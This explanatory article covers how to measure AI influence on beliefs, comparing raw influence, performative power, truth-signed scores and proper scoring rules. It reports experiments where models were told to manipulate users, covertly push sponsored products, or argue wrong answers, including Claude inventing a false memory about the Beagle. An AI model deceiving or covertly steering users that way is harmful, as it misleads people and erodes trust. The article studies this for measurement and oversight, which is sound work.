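# How to tell informing from manipulative steering when measuring AI influence on beliefs

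## What an influence metric measures, and why good answers raise it

People ask AI assistants about medicines, investments, laws and elections, and the answers change what they believe. Companies, academics and government institutes now run experiments to measure that change, largely out of concern about manipulation. They most often report *raw influence*, the size of the belief change an AI causes, regardless of its direction, its accuracy or how the AI caused it. An assistant that answers a question well also changes beliefs, which is usually why people asked, so a large figure alone doesn't show whether the AI informed people or manipulated them.

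*Informing* is changing a person's belief by giving them evidence or reasons that bear on whether it is true. *Steering* is moving beliefs in a direction chosen in advance, whatever the facts are. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Steering concerns how the direction was chosen and manipulation concerns the method, so either can occur without the other. A campaigner can give good reasons for a position chosen in advance, and a doctor can frighten a patient into a belief that the evidence fully supports. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts manipulation with *rational persuasion*, which offers reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary, but the rough contrast is enough to understand what an influence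 experiment records.

### Before, after and a control group

Most such experiments measure changes in *credence*, meaning how likely a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%. Participants state their credence before and after talking to the assistant. Some of the change would have happened anyway, since people reconsider when asked the same thing twice. So the researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that doesn't use the assistant, and subtract that group's average change from the average change among the assistant's users. If the users' average credence goes from 40% to 70% and the control group's goes from 40% to 45%, the estimated effect is 25 percentage points. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except use of the assistant.

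Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on this plan, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their position, from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third of them then read static flip cards. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which was covertly instructed to argue for one option. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for the other half it was given no tactics and told not to deceive.

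On policy and finance, the chats mostly moved people more than the cards did. On health, the model without orders to manipulate was *less* likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that people already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually effective because they were made to look like reviews from focus groups. Raw influence is measured relative to a baseline, so a more persuasive control condition makes the same assistant look weaker. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal when separating informing from steering.

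The same team calls its outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because, as a footnote explains, a participant's belief may have moved in response to persuasive cues, manipulative ones, or a mixture. Measuring the change in belief doesn't distinguish between these cases.

In a conversation, unlike with a leaflet or a flip card, the participant helps to write the treatment, as Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* They imagine a chatbot instructed to be rude. A 40-year-old therapist soon calms the exchange down, while a 22-year-old internet troll answers with an insult and things escalate. Both were assigned to the "uncivil" condition, but they had very different conversations because of who they were. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being assigned to a given assistant but not, without further assumptions,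 the effect of what the assistant and the user went on to say. In a study of beliefs, a sceptic may press the assistant for evidence while a trusting user accepts its verdict without asking, and the average effect combines both kinds of conversation.

The same design also picks up learning. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the team work, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount with both tools, even when the researchers had prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. These chatbots would have a clearly positive raw influence compared with a control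 group that did no research, but their net effect compared with the search engine is about zero. Neither figure shows that people ended up better informed. To find that out, the researchers also had to check the statements against the facts.

### Performative power

A more general measure of influence comes from work on competition among digital platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to gauge a firm's hold over its users without first having to settle what market the firm is in or what a competitive price would look like. They defined *performative power* as the largest average change a firm could cause in a population by altering its system. In symbols, for a population of $n$ people:

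$$D(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_i,\, z_i^{f})\big], \qquad P = \sup_{f} D(f)$$

This is easiest to read from the inside outwards. For person number $i$, the term $z_i$ stands for some data about them as things are, for instance the minutes they spend watching a certain kind of video. The term $z_i^{f}$ stands for the same data as it would have been if the firm had taken action $f$, say by changing its ranking rule. The function dist is whatever distance between the two the investigator chooses. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in how the person would have behaved, and the sum divided by $n$ averages over the population. The result, $D(f)$, is the average change that action $f$ would cause. Finally sup, the supremum, takes the largest of these averages across all the actions open to the firm. (Strictly it is the smallest number that none of them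 exceeds.)

To apply this to belief, let $z_i$ be a person's credence in some claim and let the distance be the absolute difference between two credences. Performative power is then the largest average shift in its users' credences that the firm could cause by changing how its assistant answers.

Nobody can test every action a firm might take, but a single experiment gives a lower bound on $P$, because $P$ is the maximum effect over all those actions. Hardt and colleagues show this with an older study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing. That is small in absolute terms, but it is 21% of the second slot's usual click rate. If one user's clicks don't affect another's, then $P \geq 0.0048$. The experiment can't give an upper bound, because even when the measured effect is tiny, some untested action could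 have an enormous one.

### The search-engine experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) made a larger measurement in *An engine not a camera*, using a browser extension called Powermeter that 85 volunteers installed. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It left some pages unchanged as a control. On others it swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It never added or rewrote anything. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks. The team kept 45,625 of them, after dropping each person's first four days and any page on which the software could not reliably identify the results.

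Google's top result drew 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. That gap of 0.19 is a loss of 44% of the result's clicks (42% in the paper's introduction). When the result moved down two places, the gap was 0.27 and it lost more than half its clicks. In the 3.2% of searches where Google would naturally show a shopping box, a one-place demotion together with advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither.

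The researchers recruited volunteers they knew or could reach by email, so the sample doesn't represent search users in general. The Bing figures are based on only about 600 searches. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain, which gives some reason to think the Google numbers aren't peculiar to this sample.

The gap of 0.19 is a lower bound for two reasons. First, Google could make far bigger changes than swapping two links. Second, opposite changes cancel out in an average difference. Suppose that in 100 searches, the top result gets 43 clicks in its usual place and 24 after the swap. At least 19 searches must have ended differently, but perhaps 25 searchers stopped clicking on the result and 6 others clicked on it only because it was in second place. The net loss would still be 19 clicks, whereas a distance would count all 31 searches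 that changed.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) repeats a thought experiment from the search study that turns these figures into an estimate a competition authority could use. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's search referrals come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. The thought experiment reduces the 66% loss for first place by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

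None of this shows whether people were right to click where they did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues name users' trust in the platform as one source of the effect, along with position itself and people's limited capacity to look through all the options. They also found that Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there, which suggests that Google's normal order reflects relevance. So part of the measured performative power probably comes from users' reasonable expectation that the first link is the best one. A search engine that ranked links at random would presumably lose its users' trust after a while, and much of its performative power as a result.

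### What a distance leaves out

A distance metric measures how far beliefs move, regardless of direction. If half of an assistant's users go from 50% to 70% confidence in a claim and the other half go from 50% to 30%, the average change is zero, but the average distance is 20 points. Distance can therefore reveal influence that the average change hides. But it doesn't account for whether the claim is true, so a shift from 40% to 70% counts as 30 points whether the claim is a fact or a hoax.

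Adding a direction to the metric doesn't by itself solve this, because direction has to be measured relative to something. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) sorts users by how they moved relative to the AI's stance: some reverse their view to match it, some become more confident in a view it shares, some lose confidence when it disagrees, some don't move, and some move away from it. The reversals would include both users who give up a false belief after the AI corrects them and users who give up a true belief after the AI tells them something false.

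Hardt and colleagues contrast *learning*, in which a firm fits its predictions to people as they are, with *steering*, in which it changes people's behaviour to better suit its goals. They measure the power to steer as the power to cause any change at all in the data. By this measure, a navigation app has performative power over traffic whether it sends drivers around a real accident or past a sponsor's restaurant. In most debate about AI and belief, steering means something narrower and worse, the pursuit of a chosen conclusion regardless of the facts. A high score for performative power is no evidence of that. Hardt and colleagues call harm and power "two distinct normative concepts", and recommend the measure for flagging situations that deserve a closer look.

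Current evidence suggests that the size of a belief shift is not even a rough sign of manipulation, so the two need separate measurements. In the policy chats that Akbulut and colleagues analysed, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8% without that instruction, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they moved on policy. Similarly, in the experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which had 1,035 conversations between people and AI, existing methods could identify manipulative tactics, but the results did not correlate with how far users' beliefs shifted.

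### Five assistants with the same score

In an invented example, five assistants each answer users who want to know whether a drug works. Every user starts with a credence of 40% that it does and ends at 70%, while a control group without an assistant stays at 40%.

| Assistant | What it gives its users | The claim that the drug works | Raw influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The evidence on both sides | True | 30 points |
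| B | An invented trial | True | 30 points |
| C | Only true, favourable facts, omitting an unfavourable trial | True | 30 points |
| D | A bare correct verdict, after which its users stop checking | True | 30 points |
| E | A fair account of the best evidence on another drug | False | 30 points |

Performative power doesn't distinguish them either. Each firm could switch off its assistant for this question, which would leave every user at 40%, so $P$ is at least 0.30 for each firm.

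Good reasoning from good evidence would produce A's 30 points. Moving from 40% to 70% raises the odds from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5. Under Bayes' rule, users should make this move if the findings A describes are 3.5 times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't. If the trials had been better and the ratio had been 20, users should have moved to about 93%, and A's raw influence would have been 53 points. An honest assistant therefore scores higher when it has stronger evidence to pass on. It could lower its score by leaving out some of the evidence, but that would make it a worse assistant.

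The other four go wrong in different ways, though E may not have gone wrong at all. B's users are closer to the truth than before, but B persuaded them by citing a trial that never took place. Every sentence C produces would pass a fact-check. D's users hold an accurate belief, and the harm comes later, if D makes a mistake and nobody is checking any more. E reported the evidence fairly, but its users ended up further from the truth. This will sometimes happen with any honest source, because three in ten of the claims that deserve a credence of 70% are false.

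So a better measure has to count the same 30 points in A's favor and against B. It has to mark C down even though C said nothing false, and record a loss among D's users that doesn't show in their current credences. It also has to avoid penalizing E for bad luck, while still recording that E's users now believe something false. Capturing all this in one number would be hard. It would also take several kinds of information, including the facts about the drug, what the assistant would have said if those facts had been different, and what its users do the next time they have a question.

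### Capacity and exercise

How much influence a firm could exert is different from how much it has exerted. Performative power measures capacity, since it is defined as the maximum effect over everything the firm might do. A before-and-after study of an assistant in its ordinary state estimates the influence exerted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an investigator can use the same framework to ask whether a platform is able to cause some change or to measure the effect of something it did.

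The search experiment shows how far a company's power to influence people can differ from its conduct. It rearranged results in the volunteers' own browsers for five months while Google changed nothing, so it estimates what Google could do if it chose. The European Commission's case, which prompted the research, concerned what Google had actually done. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while giving its own a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested milder changes than those in the case so that their figures would be a conservative lower bound on what the real conduct could have done.

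Laboratory studies of persuasive AI mostly measure capacity too, because the researchers tell the model what to promote. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the researchers randomly labelled one product in five as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When the researchers told a model to promote those products and hide that it was doing so, people picked one 40.7% of the time. Because the sponsored products were chosen at random, they were no better on average than the rest, which makes this unusually clean evidence of steering in the narrow sense. The experiment shows what a model can do when given such instructions, but not how often the assistants people actually use are given them.

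Both quantities matter, for different purposes. The firm behind the honest assistant A could replace it overnight with B, and its users, who have learned to trust A, might well believe B's invented trial. A regulator has reason to care about that capacity even if the firm never uses it. But to charge the firm with steering anyone, the regulator would need to know what the assistant told people and what they would have believed without it. The firm's logs may contain the assistant's answers, but estimating what users would otherwise have believed takes a comparison group.

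## Counting movement toward and away from the truth

The simplest repair to raw influence is to give each belief change a sign, positive if the person moved toward the correct answer and negative if they moved away from it. For one person and one claim:

$$s = (\text{after} - \text{before}) \times (2t - 1)$$

Here "before" and "after" are the person's credences, and $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the second bracket equals +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. If an assistant lowers someone's credence in a false claim from 40% to 10%, the change is −30 points, the second bracket is −1, and the score is +30. Researchers then average $s$ over people and claims and subtract the control group's average.

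In the invented drug example, A, B, C and D each score +30 because their drug works, and E scores −30 because the other drug doesn't. Only E gets a negative score, and it is arguably the wrong assistant to single out, because E reported the evidence fairly while B made up a trial and scored the same as A.

The score also needs to cover a mixture of true and false claims. An assistant that raised people's credence in every claim by ten points would score +10 if all the claims were true, but zero if half were false.

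### Toward the truth or toward the AI

Many persuasion studies use a similar formula with the AI's stance in place of the truth. *Belief shift*, one of two measures in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, is (after − before) × $a$, where $a$ is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. The other, *belief switch*, records whether the person crossed the 50% line. Users of all five assistants went from 40% to 70%, so each assistant gets a shift of +30 and a switch.

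The 304 participants in that experiment each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading an AI response. On average, they moved toward the AI by 15.4 points on the factual claims and 10.9 points on the opinions. The AI always gave the correct answer on the factual claims, so moving toward it meant moving toward the truth, and the share of correct judgments rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. If the AI had been wrong every time but just as convincing, the belief shift would still have been 15.4, but the signed accuracy score would have been −15.4. The opinions have no $t$, so only the measures relative to the AI apply to them.

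Those measures also have a practical weakness, because people don't always know the AI's stance. Participants misread it in 9.8% of trials. Using the stance that participants thought the AI had taken lowered the share of trials counted as moves against the AI from 19.3% to 12.2%. A score based on the truth avoids this problem.

### Persuaders who knew the answer

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested persuasion both toward and away from the truth. They recruited 1,242 Americans for a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone. Others discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful. Participants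 received a £5 fee, and the most accurate quiz takers and most successful human persuaders also received £10 bonuses.

Claude lied fluently when it was randomly assigned a wrong answer to defend. On a question about whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it told one quiz taker that the ship was the Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The study has no "before" answers, so this group is the baseline for the changes in brackets.

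| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |

The researchers also counted how often quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader was arguing for. This was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with humans. That comparison shows who persuades better, but like belief shift it mixes help and harm. (Techdirt's later report, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, describes experiments with 6,923 people that extend the AI's advantage to much stronger human opponents.)

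Claude's two effects on accuracy average about −1.5 points, which is close to zero and roughly what one should expect of steering in the narrow sense. If the direction in which a persuader pushes people is unrelated to the facts, its gains and losses in accuracy tend to cancel over many claims, however persuasive it is. A signed score can therefore expose some steering when the test covers enough claims. But the +12.2 points also came from steering, since Claude would have argued the opposite if the draw had gone the other way. If a firm's preferred conclusions happened to be true, its steering would show only gains in accuracy.

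Schoenegger and colleagues report that honest persuasion raised quiz takers' earnings and deception lowered them, because accuracy determined who got a bonus. This is best read as an effect on each person's chance of getting a bonus. All the quiz takers who had a persuader competed for the same 50 bonuses, so better answers from everyone wouldn't have increased the total paid out.

A follow-up with 559 people used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the quiz's forecasting questions with claims about finance and conspiracies. On the question types common to both quizzes, people chose the answer DeepSeek argued for 62.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for Claude. On those questions, they chose DeepSeek's answer 91.9% of the time when it was right, which many people would have done anyway, and 34.7% of the time when it was wrong.

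Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when it was deceptive and raised it by 12.2 points when it was honest. This difference isn't good evidence that lies persuade better than truths. People who already get 70% right can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70, so equally persuasive arguments could easily produce a larger loss than gain. The difference was also not statistically significant.

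### Chatbots that had to find the answer

In these experiments, the researchers mostly gave the AI the correct answer or made sure that it produced one. The results can therefore show how far people follow an AI, but not whether an ordinary assistant would lead them in the right direction. The experiments by Luettgau and colleagues are more informative about that because the chatbots were not given the correct answers. In the experiment comparing chatbots with web search, 1,147 people in Britain rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, then researched two of the four topics and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much people's ratings would change without research.

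Doing research increased participants' agreement with true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The team concluded that the two tools do equally well, which is slightly too strong. They had decided in advance to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible. To establish equivalence, the whole interval should fall within that range, but it extends beyond it on both sides. A modest advantage for either tool remains possible, though a large one looks unlikely. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

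Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google, although the ChatGPT users better understood what they had researched.

Luettgau and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with 1,711 more people, telling it in some conversations to be persuasive and in others to be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to accuracy. The persuasion result offers limited reassurance because the prompt told the model to use only true information and logical arguments. This allowed assistant C's selective honesty but ruled out assistant B's invented trial. The prompt also told the model to argue for opinions about policy,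 while the score measured agreement with factual statements. A model could change someone's opinion on prison sentences without changing their belief about the number of prisoners.

Researching with either tool made people's opinions on the four topics somewhat more progressive, to a similar degree. Perhaps they learned facts that favour those views, or perhaps the sources lean that way. Signed accuracy can't show which explanation is right, since there is no correct answer to whether prison sentences should be harsher.

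### A truthful bot in a social network

Outside the laboratory, people also hear from each other, and an assistant might change whom they listen to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated political statements on a five-point scale, read three responses and could then revise their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while in the treatment group one came from a bot that tailored its message to the news sources and style of argument a model predicted the person would prefer.

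On average, people moved toward the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. The researchers had told the bot which statements were true, so the difference measures how well a correct message persuades when someone has already checked the facts. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that a similar bot built to mislead could amplify misinformation. The effect held for both true and false statements, so general doubt doesn't explain it. A bot that made people doubt everything could have raised the average, because two of the three statements in each session were false.

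After each rating, participants chose three accounts to follow, and 70.2% of those offered the bot followed it at least once. They also seemed to follow more accurate people. On a scale where 0 is the most accurate answer and 4 the least, the other accounts they followed averaged 1.55, against 2.02 in the control group. Some of this gap would have appeared even if everyone had chosen at random, because the researchers left out the most accurate account each person followed to keep the bot out of the comparison. That left two ordinary participants for someone who followed the bot, but the two less accurate of three participants for someone in the control group.

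### Who decides what is true

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of which statements are true. Luettgau and colleagues drew their true statements from reports by think tanks with varied politics, and published the full list of 64, so others can dispute their choices. One statement they count as true is that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. Renewables provide about half of Britain's *electricity*, but a much smaller share of its energy, which includes petrol and gas for heating. A chatbot that explained the difference would make its users less likely to agree with the statement, and would score lower as a result. The list also counts as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some researchers did claim that, whether or not they were right.

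A few wrong labels needn't ruin a study. Each one reverses the sign of that claim's score, so if a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, and beliefs moved about as far on those claims as on the rest, the measured average is $(1 - 2e)$ times the real one. Four wrong labels out of 64 would reduce it by an eighth. Comparing two tools is safer still, because both are scored against the same labels. Both arguments fail if the mistakes all favour one political side, or if one tool is more often right about the mislabelled claims.

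A more political objection is that whoever writes the answer key decides which influence counts as informing. Several of Luettgau's team work for a government institute, and their statements cover asylum, prisons and the handling of the pandemic. They don't appear to have flattered the government. For example, they count as true the statement that inspectors found only one prison that successfully gave prisoners purposeful activity. But a less scrupulous body could easily write a key that flattered the government. One safeguard is to have people from opposing political camps label the claims separately, and keep only those they label the same way. This would also remove many of the disputed claims on which people worry most about steering. A signed score is therefore much more convincing as a check on an assistant's factual reliability than as a judgment of its politics.

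Should expert consensus count as truth? Some of the 64 statements avoid this question by describing the state of research, with openings such as "According to most studies". Such statements are easier to check, but they aren't quite what a user wants to know, since most studies can be wrong. If researchers set $t$ from the consensus, anyone who rightly disagrees with it gets a worse score, and so does an assistant that persuaded them. The usual reply is that outsiders rarely have a better guide, and that researchers can rescore old results when the consensus changes.

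The formula can also allow for experts' uncertainty if $p$, the probability that experts give to the claim, replaces $t$. At $p = 0.7$ the second bracket is 0.4, so a 30-point rise scores +12. At $p = 0.5$ every movement scores zero. Like the original, this version gives the most credit for pushing people all the way to 100%, even when experts give the claim only a 70% probability. A rule such as the Brier score fixes this flaw by penalising misplaced confidence.

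The choice of questions matters as much as the answer key. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the gain from honest Claude rose from 12.2 to 15.3 points and the loss from deceptive Claude fell from 15.1 to 10.9. The loss was larger than the gain only on the full set, and neither set is obviously the right one to use.

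One natural option is to sample the questions people really ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even political use of AI is overwhelmingly practical. Seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political turns, and a good deal of this involved dealing with public institutions. A quiz about Edvard Munch doesn't represent that use well. But the most common questions aren't always the most important. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues just after Britain's 2024 election, as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Such questions may deserve a large share of a test even if they are a small share of all chatbot use.

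A plain average treats every error alike, so wrongly believing that vaccination raises your chance of dying counts the same as wrongly believing that the prison population has tripled. Suppose an assistant moves its users 10 points toward the truth on nine pieces of trivia and 60 points away from it on a drug dose. Its average score is +3. If the dose counts ten times as much as each piece of trivia, the score is about −27. Weights do let researchers bring in their own priorities, as critics point out, but equal weights are also a choice, and one that few people would defend for this assistant. Researchers can at least fix the weights before seeing the results and publish the unweighted score as well.

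This leaves E, the fair source that turned out to be wrong. One could argue for penalizing E because its users now believe in a drug that doesn't work, and a measure of accuracy ought to reflect that. But E did nothing that A didn't do. Averaging over many claims resolves most of this conflict. If an honest assistant raises credence from 40% to 70% only when the evidence warrants 70%, it will be right seven times in ten, and its expected score is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = +12 points. The penalties are then a normal result of answering uncertain questions. Schoenegger's forecasting questions were somewhat similar. The persuaders couldn't know the outcome, so the researchers gave them the trend of the previous two weeks, which proved correct on 14 of the 18 questions. Someone who honestly argued from the trend would have misled people on the other four and still done more good than harm overall.

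Beliefs could instead be scored against what the evidence supported at the time, which would give E full credit. But then somebody would have to judge the evidence as well as the facts, and an assistant that kept relying on poor sources could keep being excused. It seems better to keep the penalty and not treat a single −30 as a sign of misconduct. Even the average can mislead when errors have a common cause. An assistant that relies on one flawed trial to answer fifty questions may be penalized fifty times for the same bad luck.

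## Scoring users' confidence before and after AI help

An assistant can move people toward the truth and still leave them far too confident. In one example, users start with 40% confidence in each of a large batch of claims, when the evidence supports 70%. An assistant that moves them to 100% leaves them certain of every claim, although about three in ten are false. Its average signed score is still +24 points, twice that of an assistant that moves them to 70%.

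Some experiments suggest that AI help inflates confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI help but overestimated their own scores by about 4. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and in one experiment randomly assigned some of them AI advice. The advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. People who relied on such advice tended not to check it thoroughly and so missed key information. However, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Credences would allow a stricter test, because people who answer 90% should be right nine times in ten.

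### Scores that reward honest credences

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and someone who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25. In the batch of claims above, users average 0.30 at a credence of 40%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.30 at 100%, so by this measure the users who ended up certain gained nothing from the assistant.

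In the drug example, assistants A, B, C and D each improve their users' score from 0.36 to 0.09, while E worsens it from 0.16 to 0.49. E's users lose slightly more than A's gain, because squaring penalizes each further step away from the truth more than the last. The Brier score is no better than the signed score at distinguishing A from B, C or D, since it depends only on the users' final confidence.

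Its advantage is that it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. Suppose a person believes a claim with credence $p$ but reports $r$. With $t$ for the truth, their expected score is

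$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-t)^2\big] = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

$$= (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the report $r$, and $(r-p)^2$ is smallest when $r = p$. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity with the sign reversed, so that higher scores are better.

The signed score fails this test because it measures how much the unsquared gap between credence and truth shrinks. Someone who is 70% confident in a claim has an expected gap of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

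The Brier score is one of many proper rules. Its main rival is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the credence that a person gave to whatever turned out to be the case. Gneiting calls it the ignorance score and credits it to Good in 1952. Under this rule A to D improve from 0.92 to 0.36, and E worsens from 0.51 to 1.20. The two rules differ most when people are confidently wrong:

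| Credence in a false claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |

The choice of scoring rule can determine which assistant scores better. Suppose the users of two assistants are each right on 98 claims out of 100, but the first assistant's users are 99.99% sure of every answer and the second's are only 90% sure. The first assistant has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.026, where lower is better), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.149 against 0.184, where lower is also better).

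### Calibration and resolution

A single score mixes two skills. *Calibration* is the match between credences and frequencies: of the claims that people give 70%, about 70% should be true. *Resolution* is how well their credences separate true claims from false ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into these parts. Group the claims by the credence people gave them. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ claims, let $c_k$ be its credence and $f_k$ the share of its claims that are true, and let $\bar f$ be the share of all the claims that are true. Then

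$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-c_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so zero is the best value. Higher resolution is better, so it has a minus sign. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of claims.

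Suppose half the claims in a set are true, and people initially give each claim a 50% chance of being true. After using an assistant, they give half the claims a 90% chance and the other half 10%, and the side they favour is right 80% of the time. For comparison, the last row shows people whom an assistant has steered to 70% or 30% regardless of the facts.

| Users' credences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
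|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10%, right 80% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 70% or 30%, right 50% of the time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The whole score clearly improved with the first assistant, but a researcher who reported only calibration would conclude that the assistant made people worse, since their calibration error rose from 0 to 0.01. People who say 50% to everything are perfectly calibrated here only because they make no attempt to tell true claims from false ones.

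The steered users' signed scores would average zero, but their Brier score would get worse because they became more confident without learning anything. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that most closely measures informing, because an assistant that pushes people in directions unrelated to the facts can't raise their resolution except by luck, however persuasive it is.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to find the parts. The method replaces each stated credence with the share of claims given that credence that were true, so 90% becomes 80% and 10% becomes 20%. The corrected credences score 0.16. The reliability term is the actual score minus this corrected score, or 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01. Someone who knows only the overall share of true claims would score 0.25, so the resolution term is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

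This also suggests that resolution is harder to come by than reliability. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, note that statistical correction can fix poor reliability but cannot add resolution. A forecasting office can apply such a correction before it publishes a forecast, but a patient deciding about surgery can't. If the patient requires 85% confidence before agreeing, the difference between 80% and 90% determines whether they have the operation.

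If people give many different credences, researchers have to group them into bins, and the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, as Siegert explains. Using too many bins is a worse problem, because with only one claim in each bin, the share that is true is always 0 or 1, and resolution looks perfect whatever the person knew.

### An AI that was usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recorded how confident people were in their answers before and after consulting an AI. They gave 192 participants four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right, and answered again. Half of them also read two arguments that the AI had written beforehand, one for each answer.

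With AI help, the estimated share of correct answers rose from 56.2% to 69.0% (the raw share afterwards was 71%). But the AI alone got 75%, so people would have done better by copying its answers. They also became too sure of the AI, as their estimated credence in its preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%.

Reading arguments for both answers made the final Brier score worse (0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who hadn't seen the arguments). These figures probably add up the squared errors on both answers, as Brier's original formula did, which makes them twice as large as scores on the single-answer scale. On that scale, people who were certain of everything and right 69% of the time would score 0.31, so 0.329 would be implausibly bad. Halved, the scores are about 0.19 and 0.16.

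The result depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the researchers had fixed in advance at one question in four, so it doesn't show that withholding the two sides' arguments is better in general. Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate, but those who hadn't read the arguments deferred to the AI with more confidence, and the AI was usually right. When it was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were more often right.

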